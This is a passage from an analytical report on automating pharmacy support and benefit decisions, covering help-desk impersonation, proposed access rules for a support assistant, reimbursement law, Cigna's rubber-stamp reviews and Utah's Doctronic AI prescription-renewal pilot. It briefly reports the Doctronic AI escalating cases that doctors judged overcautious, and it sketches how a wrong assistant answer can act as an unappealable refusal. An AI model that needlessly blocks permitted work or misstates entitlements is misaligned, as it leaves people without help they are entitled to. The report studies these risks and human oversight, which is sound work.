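Someone who has never worked in a pharmacy could send the same Saturday message, saying that she can't log in, a patient is waiting, and she needs her access back now. Nothing in the wording would distinguish her from the real pharmacist.

Criminals use this approach. In April 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services warned hospitals about callers who posed as finance staff, persuaded IT help desks to give them access and diverted insurers' payments. In 2025, the American manufacturer Clorox sued its IT contractor Cognizant, alleging that help desk staff had given a caller passwords without checking the caller's identity. Clorox estimated that the attack that followed caused about $380 million in damage, and Cognizant denied responsibility. Neither case involved a pharmacy support desk.

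People staffed these desks, and handing the case to a human supporter is no safeguard if she knows only what the caller tells her. She may even be easier to rush than a program, because she can imagine the patient at the counter. The pharmacy needs a check that the caller doesn't control, such as calling back on the number already in the customer register or asking the pharmacy owner to confirm. The supporter also needs her manager's backing when she refuses a caller who turns out to be genuine, because a reprimand will make her quicker to say yes the next time.

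Finland follows the same principle by posting cards and activation codes separately. The German provider D-Trust sent some professional cards to the wrong recipients, according to heise online's report on the card exchange. The cards were useless without a PIN, so the mistake was not enough on its own to open a patient's record, and the provider blocked the cards immediately.

### What read-only access would change

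Letting an assistant look up a certificate's status seems feasible in Finland. DVV has a searchable directory of health care certificates. Pirinen (2025), in *Ajankohtaista DVV:llä*, announced that searches would require a login from January 2026 and that client organisations could apply for access. It is unclear whether a software supplier's assistant would qualify.

| Why the login fails | Status lookup | What is still needed |
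|---|---|---|
| The card has expired | Expired | A visit to a registration point |
| The issuer has closed the certificate | Revoked | A new card from the issuer |
| The chip is broken | Valid | A test with another reader, then a replacement card |
| The employee lacks a role | Valid | A manager's decision and a supporter's change |
| The national login service is down | Valid | A look at the service's status page |
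| The person asking isn't the cardholder | Valid | An identity check |

The lookup makes a handover unnecessary in the first two rows. In the other four it returns "valid", which doesn't solve the problem and, in the last row, could lead a supporter to trust an impostor. Pharmadata's desk gets about 16 access and certificate tickets per working day, but Ståhlberg doesn't break them down by cause, so it is unknown how many handovers the lookup would prevent.

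Read access also needs limits, because a stranger shouldn't be able to find out whether a named pharmacist's card is active. Pharmadata already offers its guides through a closed pharmacy network, and the assistant could limit lookups to users on that network. This would identify the pharmacy making the lookup, but not the person.

The best use of the expiry date may be an automatic reminder rather than a conversation. A simple program could alert each pharmacist two months before her card expires, while she can still renew online, which would keep many expired cards from reaching the desk.

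### Rules for access requests

Like the rules for dose dispensing, the following rules are a proposal that a company would have to test. The first and third should be technical limits rather than instructions to the model.

1. The assistant may find guides, link to self-service portals and suggest harmless tests. Its account can't create, change or revoke anyone's access.
2. It reports a certificate's status only from a lookup, with the time of the lookup, and never infers it from symptoms or from the date on the card. Without a lookup, it hands the question to a supporter.
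3. Any request for more access than the user already had waits for a supporter, an identity check through contact details already on file, and approval from the pharmacy's manager. Urgency doesn't shorten this.
4. When someone reports a lost or stolen card, the assistant gives the revocation service's number in its first reply and doesn't wait for a supporter.
5. If nobody at a pharmacy can dispense, the assistant alerts the on-call supporter at any hour and sends the outage procedure at once. If colleagues can still work, the case waits for opening hours.
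6. After an identity check, the on-call supporter may restore permissions that the user had the day before in the company's own software. The restored access ends on the next working day unless a manager confirms it.
7. Before anyone removes a system certificate from an approved list, a supporter checks which automatic runs depend on it.

Rule 6 speeds up emergency access but carries some risk. An impostor who passed the identity check would have access for a weekend, long enough to read many records. A company that considers this too risky could limit emergency access to fetching and dispensing prescriptions for patients at the counter, if its software allows such a narrow role.

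## Reimbursement: explaining a rule and deciding a claim

Ståhlberg names billing, along with reporting, as the clearest example of work that suits automation, and it averaged 4.09 out of 5 in her test. But she also lists reimbursement among the areas where human supporters should keep the final decision. Many pharmacy bills contain a reimbursement, so the same question could fall under both recommendations, which seem to conflict.

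Looking at what the pharmacy wants done, rather than which topic it mentions, mostly resolves the conflict. Many billing queries in the test were about the first steps of finding a fault, which old tickets described well. An assistant can help with those steps without deciding whether a patient is entitled to reimbursement.

### Four acts

| Act | Typical question | Who or what should settle it |
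|---|---|---|
| Explaining a rule | "Why do customers pay more in January?" | Assistant, from the current instructions |
| Correcting an invoice | "We billed the wrong payer. What now?" | Pharmacy staff, with the assistant or a supporter explaining the steps |
| Calculating a fixed entitlement | "What does she pay today?" | An ordinary program with the payer's data |
| Judging whether a patient qualifies | "Is her illness severe enough for the higher rate?" | The payer, on medical evidence |

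**Explaining a rule** goes wrong mainly when the rule has changed. A Finnish patient pays at most EUR 636.12 for reimbursable medicines in 2026, and Kela's *Credit for medicine costs* gives a maximum of EUR 650.56 for 2027. The payers change too. In October and November 2026, Kela notified pharmacies that four workplace sickness funds were ceasing to operate as sickness funds under the Health Insurance Act. An assistant that learned from old tickets, as Ståhlberg's did, could keep sending bills to those funds.

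**Correcting an invoice** follows stable steps. The standard for pharmacy invoices to insurers from Finanssiala, the Finnish finance industry's association, includes an agreed way to correct them. But a correction changes who owes what, and a pharmacy that sends a new invoice without cancelling the old one may be paid twice. Someone who knows what the customer bought should therefore confirm the correction. An invoice that names a customer and a medicine also reveals something about the customer's health. Ståhlberg argues that routine billing work doesn't involve sensitive data, which is true of a question about where to find a button but not of such an invoice.

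Calculating a fixed entitlement doesn't require a language model. The same price, rate and running total must always give the same answer, and an ordinary program guarantees this, unlike a language model. The assistant can pass on the program's result and explain it.

**Judging whether a patient qualifies** is different because the rule doesn't fully define who does. In Finland, patients normally get reimbursed for only one month's supply of an expensive medicine at a time, but Kela can give special permission for three. It bases the decision on the patient's "overall situation", and neither a severe illness nor a distant pharmacy is enough by itself. Someone would have to decide what else counts before a program could apply that rule.

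A single benefit can depend on both automatic checks and clinical judgement. To get part of the fee for dose dispensing back from Kela, a patient must be at least 75 and have at least six suitable, reimbursable medicines when the service starts. A program can check both conditions. A doctor must also have looked for incompatible or redundant medicines and found the service necessary, which takes clinical judgement. The doctor then writes "annosjakelu" (dose dispensing) on the prescription, and after that a program only has to look for that word.

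### One purchase through the Finnish scheme

Suppose a woman has already paid this year's initial deductible. Her doctor diagnoses a chronic illness and prescribes a medicine that costs EUR 60. Patients get 40% of the price back, or 65% if their illness meets certain criteria.

| Step | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|
| Does the scheme cover the medicine, and at which rates? | The Pharmaceuticals Pricing Board, once for all patients |
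| Which patients qualify for 65%? | Kela's written medical criteria, once for all patients |
| Does this woman qualify? | A Kela official, on medical evidence |
| What does she pay today? | Fixed arithmetic at the counter |
| Is she buying too much, or too early? | Fixed arithmetic at the counter |
| Was the payment correct? | Kela's auditors, at a few pharmacies |

Kela (2023) sets out the criteria in a 20-page decision, in force since January 2024. The woman applies with a medical certificate from her doctor to show that she meets them. According to Kela's *How applications are processed*, an administrative specialist decides each application, and Kela's medical advisers neither grant nor reject applications. Kela's published list of automated decisions doesn't include medicine reimbursement.

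Until Kela decides, the pharmacy deducts EUR 24 and she pays EUR 36. At the 65% rate she would pay EUR 21. If Kela grants the right later, she may be able to claim the difference of EUR 15. According to Kela's *How to apply for the right to reimbursement*, she must have bought the medicine after the diagnosis and must apply within six months of the purchase, and the claim can cover at most three months' supply.

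The reimbursement rules applied at the pharmacy counter leave no room for discretion. Kela's *Can you get reimbursement for medicine costs?* explains that one purchase can cover at most 100 days, and that after a three-month supply the next reimbursement can come three weeks before the tablets run out. A patient who takes one tablet a day from a pack of 100 can therefore be reimbursed again from about day 79. But this calculation depends on the dosage on the prescription. If her doctor has doubled the dose by telephone and nobody has updated the prescription, the program will refuse to reimburse a purchase she needs.

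Harsia-Alatalo (2024), a pharmacist at Kela, reports that pharmacies deducted more than 99% of medicine reimbursements directly from the price in 2023. About three million people received EUR 1.8 billion in total. Kela counted 36.5 million direct reimbursement contacts of all kinds in 2025. If an official spent one minute on each, the work would take roughly 360 full-time employees. Humans could not approve every purchase, so they keep authority over this system by setting the rules and judging who qualifies.

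For some restricted medicines, the prescriber makes the judgement. In *Erillisselvitys ja lääkekorvaus apteekissa*, Harsia-Alatalo describes a note the prescriber writes on the prescription. The pharmacy can give the reimbursement if the note matches the wording Kela requires. This check is easy to automate, but it can't show whether the patient has the form of the illness that the note describes.

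### The Danish version

In Denmark the doctor applies for an individual subsidy on the patient's behalf, and the medicines agency, Lægemiddelstyrelsen, decides the application. Its guide *Vejledning til brug af tilskudsmodulet i FMK* (2019) describes three kinds of subsidy. One is for medicines without a general subsidy. Another is for patients who can't use the cheapest equivalent, for instance because they are allergic to an additive in it. The third pays for all prescribed medicines once a doctor has judged that the patient has only weeks or months to live.

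Fixed rules in the application form block a request for an individual subsidy on a medicine that already has a general one, and warn about duplicates. Sundhedsdatastyrelsen's *Vejledning Medicintilskudsansøgning i FMK-online* (2025) also allows a doctor's assistant to prepare a draft, but the agency receives it only after the doctor has approved it, and the assistant can't answer the agency's follow-up questions.

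When the agency grants a subsidy, the decision reaches the national subsidy register the following night. A patient who goes to the pharmacy before then may pay the full price, even though the doctor can already see the approval. If the pharmacy asks the support desk why, an assistant without access to the register can only say that this delay is one possible cause.

### When an explanation becomes a refusal

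Suppose the Finnish woman's pharmacist asks the support assistant, "Can she get 65% for this?" and it answers, "No, the reimbursement is 40%." This is correct for today's purchase. But if the pharmacist passes it on as a general answer, the woman may never apply to Kela, and she would then lose EUR 15 every time she buys the medicine.

Because nobody has refused her anything, she gets no written decision, reasons or appeal instructions, and Kela has no record of her interest. This may well be the most harmful kind of reimbursement error for a support desk, because she could at least contest a wrong formal decision.

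An assistant can avoid this by giving the current rate, naming what could change it, and saying who decides and how to apply. It should never tell a pharmacy that a patient is or isn't entitled to a rate that requires an application. A wrong "yes" also does harm, since the patient may buy an expensive medicine expecting a reimbursement she won't get.

Prescription notes need similar care. An assistant can quote the wording Kela requires, but if the pharmacist then asks the doctor to "add this sentence", the doctor may copy it without considering whether it is true. The pharmacist should instead ask the doctor whether the patient meets the criterion, and the assistant's answer can be worded to prompt that question.

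### Finland's law on automated decisions

Finnish authorities may make some decisions with no human involved. The rules are in chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect on 1 May 2023. Finlex's *434/2003* (2003), the Act's text in the state's legal database, sets these conditions:

- The case requires no case-specific consideration, or an official has already dealt with the part that does.
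- The decision follows from the law and from processing rules that people wrote in advance.
- The recipient can ask the authority for a correction free of charge, and an automated system may not decide that request.
- The decision states that it was automated and where to find the authority's published decision to introduce the system.

The Act allows a decision to be automated without a right to a correction if the system approves what the person asked for and the claim concerns nobody else. This makes approvals easier to automate, but the Act doesn't reserve refusals for humans.

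Kela's *Toimeentulotuen laskun automaattinen hylkääminen ja päätöksen antaminen* (2026) introduced automatic refusals in social assistance, the last-resort benefit, from 1 June 2026. Recipients can send Kela their healthcare bills, and software can refuse a bill for an appointment that the patient missed without cancelling, because basic social assistance never covers such fees. Under the processing rules, certain cases go to an official, and staff check a random sample of the automatic decisions. Nobody signs each refusal, but a named person, the head of a Kela unit, made the decision to start using them.

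The refusals affect people with very little money, but the question is narrow, and an official who read each bill would have to give the same answer. A patient who missed her appointment because an ambulance had taken her elsewhere has a good argument, but it is mainly against the clinic's fee, and she can still raise it with a human at Kela.

In a second example, Mela, which insures farmers, automatically refuses its own sickness allowance when Kela has found the applicant able to work (Mela, 2024). This refusal is harder to defend as a matter of simple fact, because the program relies on a medical judgement by someone at another institution. If that judgement was wrong, the farmer receives two wrong refusals, and correcting Kela's leaves Mela's in place unless someone reopens it.

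A language model that read medical certificates and decided who qualifies would not fit these rules. Hirvonen (2023), a legal researcher, wrote that the bill behind the chapter covered only rule-based, fully automated decisions, and Kela says it doesn't use rules based on machine learning for such decisions. An authority must be able to show that its processing rules are lawful, which is hard if nobody can write them down.

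The law has a gap where a human takes part only in name. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, says that preparing a draft for an officer isn't automated decision-making under the Act. That is reasonable if the officer reads the draft. If she approves every draft unread, the decision carries her name and the applicant isn't told that a machine made it. EU law may still treat such a draft as the decision, as in the SCHUFA case.

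### The AI Act's entry on public benefits

The AI Act's high-risk entry on public benefits, point 5 of Annex III, covers assessing who is eligible and deciding whether to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" benefits. Unlike the Finnish Act, the entry does not distinguish between approving and refusing, and it applies equally to withholding money and taking it back.

Kela's present automation is probably outside the AI Act. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules defined by humans, and Kela describes its own systems this way. The Act could therefore cover a language model that helps an official with ten applications but not a program that refuses thousands of bills by fixed rules.

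For private insurance, point 5 covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It doesn't mention the handling of claims.

### American laws on refusing care

American health insurers often refuse to pay for a treatment because they consider it not medically necessary. This is a judgement about one patient, so it belongs to the fourth act. Several states have restricted the use of software to make this judgement.

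| State law | In force from | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | 1 January 2025 | Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may decide medical necessity; software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground |
| Texas, SB 815 | 1 September 2025 | An automated system may not make a refusal, even in part |
| Maryland, HB 820 | 1 October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care |
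| Nebraska, LB 77 | 1 January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal on medical necessity |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | 1 July 2026 | A medical director must review each such refusal and use independent judgement |

California's law covers more than automatic refusals. An insurer that approves ten sessions of physiotherapy instead of twenty has modified the care, and one that leaves a request unanswered for weeks has delayed it. But the law applies only to decisions about medical necessity, so software can still refuse a claim because the patient's policy has lapsed. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers' self-funded health plans, which cover more than half of Americans insured through work.

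In January 2026, Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, began a related experiment, due to run until the end of 2031. Under its WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), technology companies in six states use AI to screen requests for services such as implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes. Any refusal must be made by a licensed clinician, who is qualified to disagree with the software. But she works for a company that earns a share of the money Medicare saves, so the company gains when she accepts a recommendation to refuse.

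### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the American insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which it would pay. If they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor to refuse. According to internal documents, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that he and his colleagues signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

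Cigna rejected this account as biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, involved no AI, and helped to pay doctors faster for common, fairly cheap procedures. It also said nobody went without care because of the reviews, since they took place after treatment, but patients could still be left with the bill.

The doctors were qualified to judge medical necessity, and they presumably had the formal power to approve a claim. But they lacked time and, according to the former doctor, didn't look at the information. If the documents are accurate, this was nominal review on a very large scale. A law that only required a doctor's signature would not have prevented it. Arizona's requirement for individual review comes closer to doing so, although it sets no minimum time.

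Cigna's defence leaves open whether matching the codes was enough to settle these claims. If it was, the doctors added nothing, and the company could have called the refusals automatic and published the list. If it wasn't, someone needed to read the files. Finland's law forces an authority to choose between these positions, because it allows an unreviewed decision only where no case-specific judgement is needed, and the letter must say that the decision was automated.

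Openness alone doesn't correct errors that nobody contests. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal against one type of PxDx refusal. Finland also relies on people to ask for corrections, and someone who needs social assistance may not have the energy to contest a bill. Kela's random checks can find errors that nobody complains about if the sample is large enough.

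### Approve automatically, refuse only by hand

A popular proposal is to let software approve claims but require a human to refuse them. Its appeal is that patients with valid claims get their money at once, and no claim is refused by software alone. A wrongly refused patient may go without her medicine, while the payer can usually afford a mistaken payment.

The rule is hard to apply because many decisions approve part of a claim and refuse the rest. When the pharmacy's system gave the Finnish woman 40%, it approved EUR 24 and withheld another EUR 15. A program allowed only to approve claims could produce the same result by always approving the lower rate. Delay creates a similar problem, because if every claim the software can't approve waits for an official, a patient who can't afford the full price today is in effect refused until the official decides. California's "deny, delay or modify"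 therefore describes the decisions that should need a human better than "refuse" does.

Some refusals don't need human review. The Danish system uses separate terms for applications the agency dismisses because the patient already has a valid subsidy and applications it turns down because the patient doesn't meet the criteria. Human review is essential for the second kind but adds little to the first. Sending both to the same official would also fill her queue with cases where refusal is plainly right, which could lead her to stop reading them. Cigna's doctors faced the same risk, since their queue consisted entirely of proposed refusals.

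The rule's larger weakness is that it doesn't protect against wrong approvals, and the payer doesn't always bear the loss. With direct reimbursement, the pharmacy hands over the medicine, deducts the benefit from the price and collects that amount from the payer. Suppose a pharmacy has 4,000 reimbursed purchases a month with an average reimbursement of EUR 40, and its software wrongly approves 0.5% of them. That is 20 purchases and EUR 800 a month, or EUR 9,600 a year. If the payer then demands the money back, the pharmacy must either bear the loss or ask customers to pay for medicines they took months ago.

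Such errors can go unnoticed for a long time. Kela audited 15 of Finland's 833 pharmacies in 2025, choosing some by risk and some at random (Kela, 2026). At that rate, the average pharmacy would be audited about once every 55 years. Kela carried out 52 audits over the previous four years. In the United States, the companies that manage medicine claims for insurers audit pharmacies more often, and many states have passed laws to stop these companies from taking back whole payments over clerical errors.

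A better version of the rule would treat a demand for repayment as a late refusal. Software could flag a payment as doubtful, but only a human could decide to reclaim it, after hearing from the pharmacy. The payer would bear the loss if its data or software had caused the error. The payer would also check a random sample of approvals every month, so that a mistake in a rule would cost EUR 800 instead of EUR 9,600.

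The support desk needs a record for the same reason. If an assistant tells a pharmacy that a purchase qualifies and an auditor later disagrees, the pharmacy should be able to show the answer, its date and the instruction it was based on. Without that record, the pharmacy pays for an error it could not have noticed.

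## When a decision could pass to the system

Ståhlberg wants supporters to keep the final decision until the assistant "can be fully trusted". Nobody could test whether a company has met that condition, because it doesn't specify the task, the acceptable error rate, which humans the assistant has to match, or who announces that it has passed. Managers could declare it met next month or never, depending on how cautious they are.

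The US state of Utah has tried to make a similar condition concrete in a test of whether an AI system can renew prescriptions without a doctor. Renewing prescriptions is very different from software support, but the state has published its agreement with the company, some results and part of its dispute with the medical board.

### How Utah's pilot works

The company Doctronic offers a chatbot that renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines, including drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The system checks the label against a national prescription database and asks her about side effects, allergies, other medicines and new illnesses. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the request to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled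 drugs.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

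In the third phase, the system works alone and escalates by its own rules, for instance when it detects conflicting information or a possible complication. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor in any phase.

Accounts of the phases differ. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article on a site about AI and medicine, says the figures of 250 and 1,000 refer to requests in each group of medicines. The signed agreement counts patients and doesn't mention groups. It lists medicines in about nine classes, so if these are the groups, the article's version would require about 2,250 advance reviews instead of 250.

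Utah's agreement defines the task fairly well and names benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no figure that any of them must reach.

### Renewing is not dispensing

Renewing a prescription means deciding that a treatment should continue, which is normally the prescriber's decision. The pharmacist still decides whether to dispense the medicine. Under the agreement, each AI renewal she receives must carry a label identifying its source, and she can refer it to a Doctronic doctor if she has doubts. Drug Topics (2026) therefore describes pharmacists as central to the pilot.

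Success in Utah would therefore be weak evidence that an assistant could decide whether a changed Furix dose can wait for the next roll of pouches, and even weaker evidence about who should have access to a prescription system.

The pilot also needed the state's permission. Because the law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, Utah's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic during the trial. A pharmacy software company cannot waive such rules itself, so it can pass to its assistant only the decisions its support staff were entitled to make, which never included choosing the dose.

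### Results, objections and latest status

Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. According to Nonalgorithmic, these figures come from Doctronic's reports to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and KUER, a Utah radio station, published on 22 October. Doctronic puts its agreement with human doctors at 97% and says there have been no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the company's figures for the state.

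The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, it called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal, and that they could change or cancel it at any time. This reply defends the first phase well but not the third, which removes most of the review that makes the first phase safe. The department also told KUER that the law hadn't required it to consult the board (*Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription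 program*, 2026).

The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has stayed out of the dispute. An FDA spokesperson said the agency hadn't authorised any AI chatbots, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for permission. They regard their system as part of medical practice, which states regulate. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants the pilot suspended, cites a New England Journal of Medicine article that says the chatbot should probably count as a device.

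Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So doctors were still checking every renewal, although the pilot is best known for renewing prescriptions without them. The original 12 months ended in October 2026, but the agreement allows one extension of up to a year, and Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November.

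Meanwhile, Utah has widened the experiment. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported new projects in acne care and postpartum physical therapy. One lets an AI system issue a patient's first acne prescription, though a doctor must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

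### What a clean sample can prove

If doctors review 250 renewals and find no harmful error, the true error rate could still be well above zero, because a rare error may not have come up yet.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no error in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask which values of *p* would make a clean result less likely than 5%, and rule those out. The highest value left is approximately

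*p* = 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Cases without a harmful error | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Harmful errors per 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Utah's first two phases cover 1,250 patients. If each patient had one renewal and no harmful errors occurred, the true rate could still be as high as one harmful error in about 420 renewals. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without a harmful error. Doctronic completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, and at that pace it would need more than 37 years to reach 30,000.

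If the sample contains one harmful error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the number of cases needed for the same proof rises to about 47,000.

The real limits are probably higher than those in the table, because the rule assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only 40%, a sample of 250 with no detected errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%, rather than 1.2%.

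The rule also applies only to the mix of cases in the sample. If five of the 250 renewals were for blood thinners, the clean record is almost no evidence about blood thinners, where the true error rate could be as high as 45%. It therefore matters whether Utah counts its 250 by patient or by group of medicines. A random sample of ordinary patients would also contain hardly any deliberate attempts to trick the system. An outside firm's security test found weaknesses to such attempts, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page.

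Nonalgorithmic reports 13 renewals in Utah's pilot that raised safety concerns and on which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. It doesn't give the total number of renewals they reviewed. If they reviewed 600, the share is 2.2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.2% to 3.7%. A safety concern is less serious than a harmful error, and a doctor who reviews in advance can stop the renewal. But if even a few of the 13 would have hurt someone, the pilot's rate of harmful errors is far above 1 in 10,000.

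### Agreement with doctors is a different measure

The 97% figure counts every renewal that either of two doctors found appropriate. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. (It had completed a much smaller share of all requests by September, perhaps because many never reached a recommendation.) The first doctor to review those renewal recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and a second doctor looked at the cases where the first wanted more information.

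A second opinion could therefore only raise the score. Nobody reports sending the other 91% to a second doctor, who might have objected to some of them. If the company had counted only renewals that two doctors approved, the score could not have exceeded 91%.

When a doctor disagrees with the AI, the AI isn't necessarily wrong. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah says that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a respectable result, but measuring agreement with doctors has a limit, because a system can't score much higher than doctors score against one another.

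The AI and the doctor can agree and both be wrong, because the reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner has developed a stomach ulcer and doesn't mention it. The AI renews the prescription, the doctor reads the same answers and approves, and the case counts as agreement. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, explain that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The expired certificate raised the same problem, but here the missing information can lead to a haemorrhage.

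Reviewers may also agree with the AI because they saw its recommendation first. An agreement rate gives every case the same weight, although one bad renewal of a blood thinner matters more than 50 disagreements about hay fever tablets.

Agreement between doctors and the AI can rise while safety falls. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's escalations overcautious, and Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the company removed all of these overcautious escalations, the AI would recommend renewal in about 81% of cases instead of 72%. Doctors would probably agree with most of the additional recommendations, but any dangerous exceptions would also go through. But the state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing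 pilot*.

Measuring safety requires finding out what happened to the patients. Doctronic must report adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who ends up in a hospital may not think to tell the chatbot's maker. For a support desk, the equivalent follow-up is phoning the pharmacy a few days later to ask whether the advice worked.

### Which humans to compare with

A fair standard for a program depends on how well humans do the same job. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes this comparison in response to critics who objected that Doctronic can't see a patient's full health record. The office replied that many humans also renew prescriptions without it. In busy clinics, a covering doctor may work through a queue of requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most American states can supply an emergency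 refill from the dispensing history alone.

For some patients, the realistic alternative to renewal by the chatbot is no renewal at all. The memo cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and another that links 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. The chatbot could prevent only some of those deaths, since people skip medicines for many reasons besides a missing renewal.

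The argument is fair within limits that the memo acknowledges. A pharmacist who gives an emergency refill may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Past test results matter most in long-term treatment, which is all the pilot covers. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and metformin, a diabetes drug, although the memo says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The memo itself gives thyroid tests and metformin patients' kidney values as examples of what a full record would add.

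The memo gives no rate of harmful errors for any of the human channels, and it states that precise national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited. Current practice must be measured before "no worse than current practice" can serve as a threshold.

A support desk could compare the assistant with its own supporters by giving both the same cases, with the supporters working at their normal pace, and having a judge mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. If supporters give a harmful answer in 2% of cases and the company wants to show that the assistant is at most one percentage point worse, it needs roughly 2,400 cases for each, assuming the usual 5% risk of passing an assistant that is too error-prone and an 80% chance of passing a good one. Rare and severe errors would take too many cases to compare this way, so the company has to set an absolute limit on them instead.

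### Who declares the condition met

In Utah, the company collects the data, its own doctors did the first reviews, and the state's AI office decides whether the next phase can begin. The office consulted clinicians before the launch, but the five people who oversee the pilot are AI specialists, none of them a doctor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the newspaper that the state should have demanded data on renewals before the launch and was mostly taking the company's word.

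Utah has since begun an independent evaluation and set up a working group with the medical board. It would have been better to arrange both before the first patient, because nobody would have had results to defend yet.

A support desk has the same conflict of interest on a smaller scale. A company that builds the assistant, runs the desk and saves money on every automated answer shouldn't be the only judge of whether the answers are safe. It can keep the decision and still let others check the evidence. A pharmacist from outside the company could grade the sampled answers about medicines, and customers could see the results. One named person should then either sign the transfer or refuse it.

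Whoever signs should also bear some of the liability for mistakes, and that includes a company that trusts its system enough to remove the doctor. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026, the AI office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

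### One task, with a threshold set in advance

The phrase "fully trusted" is too broad because it treats trust as a property of the assistant. An assistant can deserve trust for explaining an error code but not for judging whether a patient can wait. Decisions should pass to the system task by task, with each task narrow enough that its errors have similar causes and consequences.

Utah moved in this direction after the board's protest. It removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For certain blood thinners, the office in effect made renewal a separate task with its own proposed conditions: questions about bleeding before every renewal, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and current laboratory values on file.

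The highest acceptable error rate depends on what an error costs. In the earlier example, the limit was 1% for a wrong answer that costs €1,000 and 0.05% for one that costs €20,000. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 cases without an error to show that the system meets the first limit, and about 6,000 for the second. Pharmadata could collect 300 device tickets in roughly three weeks, if someone checks the outcomes. For dose dispensing, collecting 30,000 cases would take about 13 years.

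The company must fix the threshold and the number of cases before it starts testing. Otherwise it can keep adjusting the assistant and retesting until a test shows no errors. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of handling 300 cases without an error, so over ten such tests the chance of at least one error-free result is about 40%.

For rare tasks, reducing the cost of errors is often easier than proving that errors are rare. Suppose a desk gets five requests each weekend to restore an employee's lost permissions, and the company wants the assistant to decide them after a separate identity check. The likely mistake is restoring a role that the manager had removed on purpose. If that mistake costs €20,000 on average, the company would need 6,000 cases without an error to show that it is rare enough, which would take 23 years. If the restored role covers only patients at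 the counter and ends on Monday, the average cost might be €1,000. The company would need 300 such cases, which would take a little over a year.

### Sampling and retesting after the transfer

The evidence for letting the assistant make a decision becomes outdated as Kela changes its instructions, pharmacies get new software, and employees start asking the assistant harder questions because it answered the easy ones. Somebody therefore has to keep checking a random sample of its decisions for as long as it has that authority.

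A fixed number of cases works better than a percentage for setting the size of that sample. At the pilot's pace of fewer than 70 completed renewals a month, Utah's 5–10% would mean between three and seven reviews. If the error rate had risen to 5%, reviewers checking seven cases would see no errors in 70% of months. By the rule of three, reviewing 60 random cases a month gives a 95% chance of catching at least one error at that rate. The reviewers shouldn't see the assistant's answer until they have written their own.

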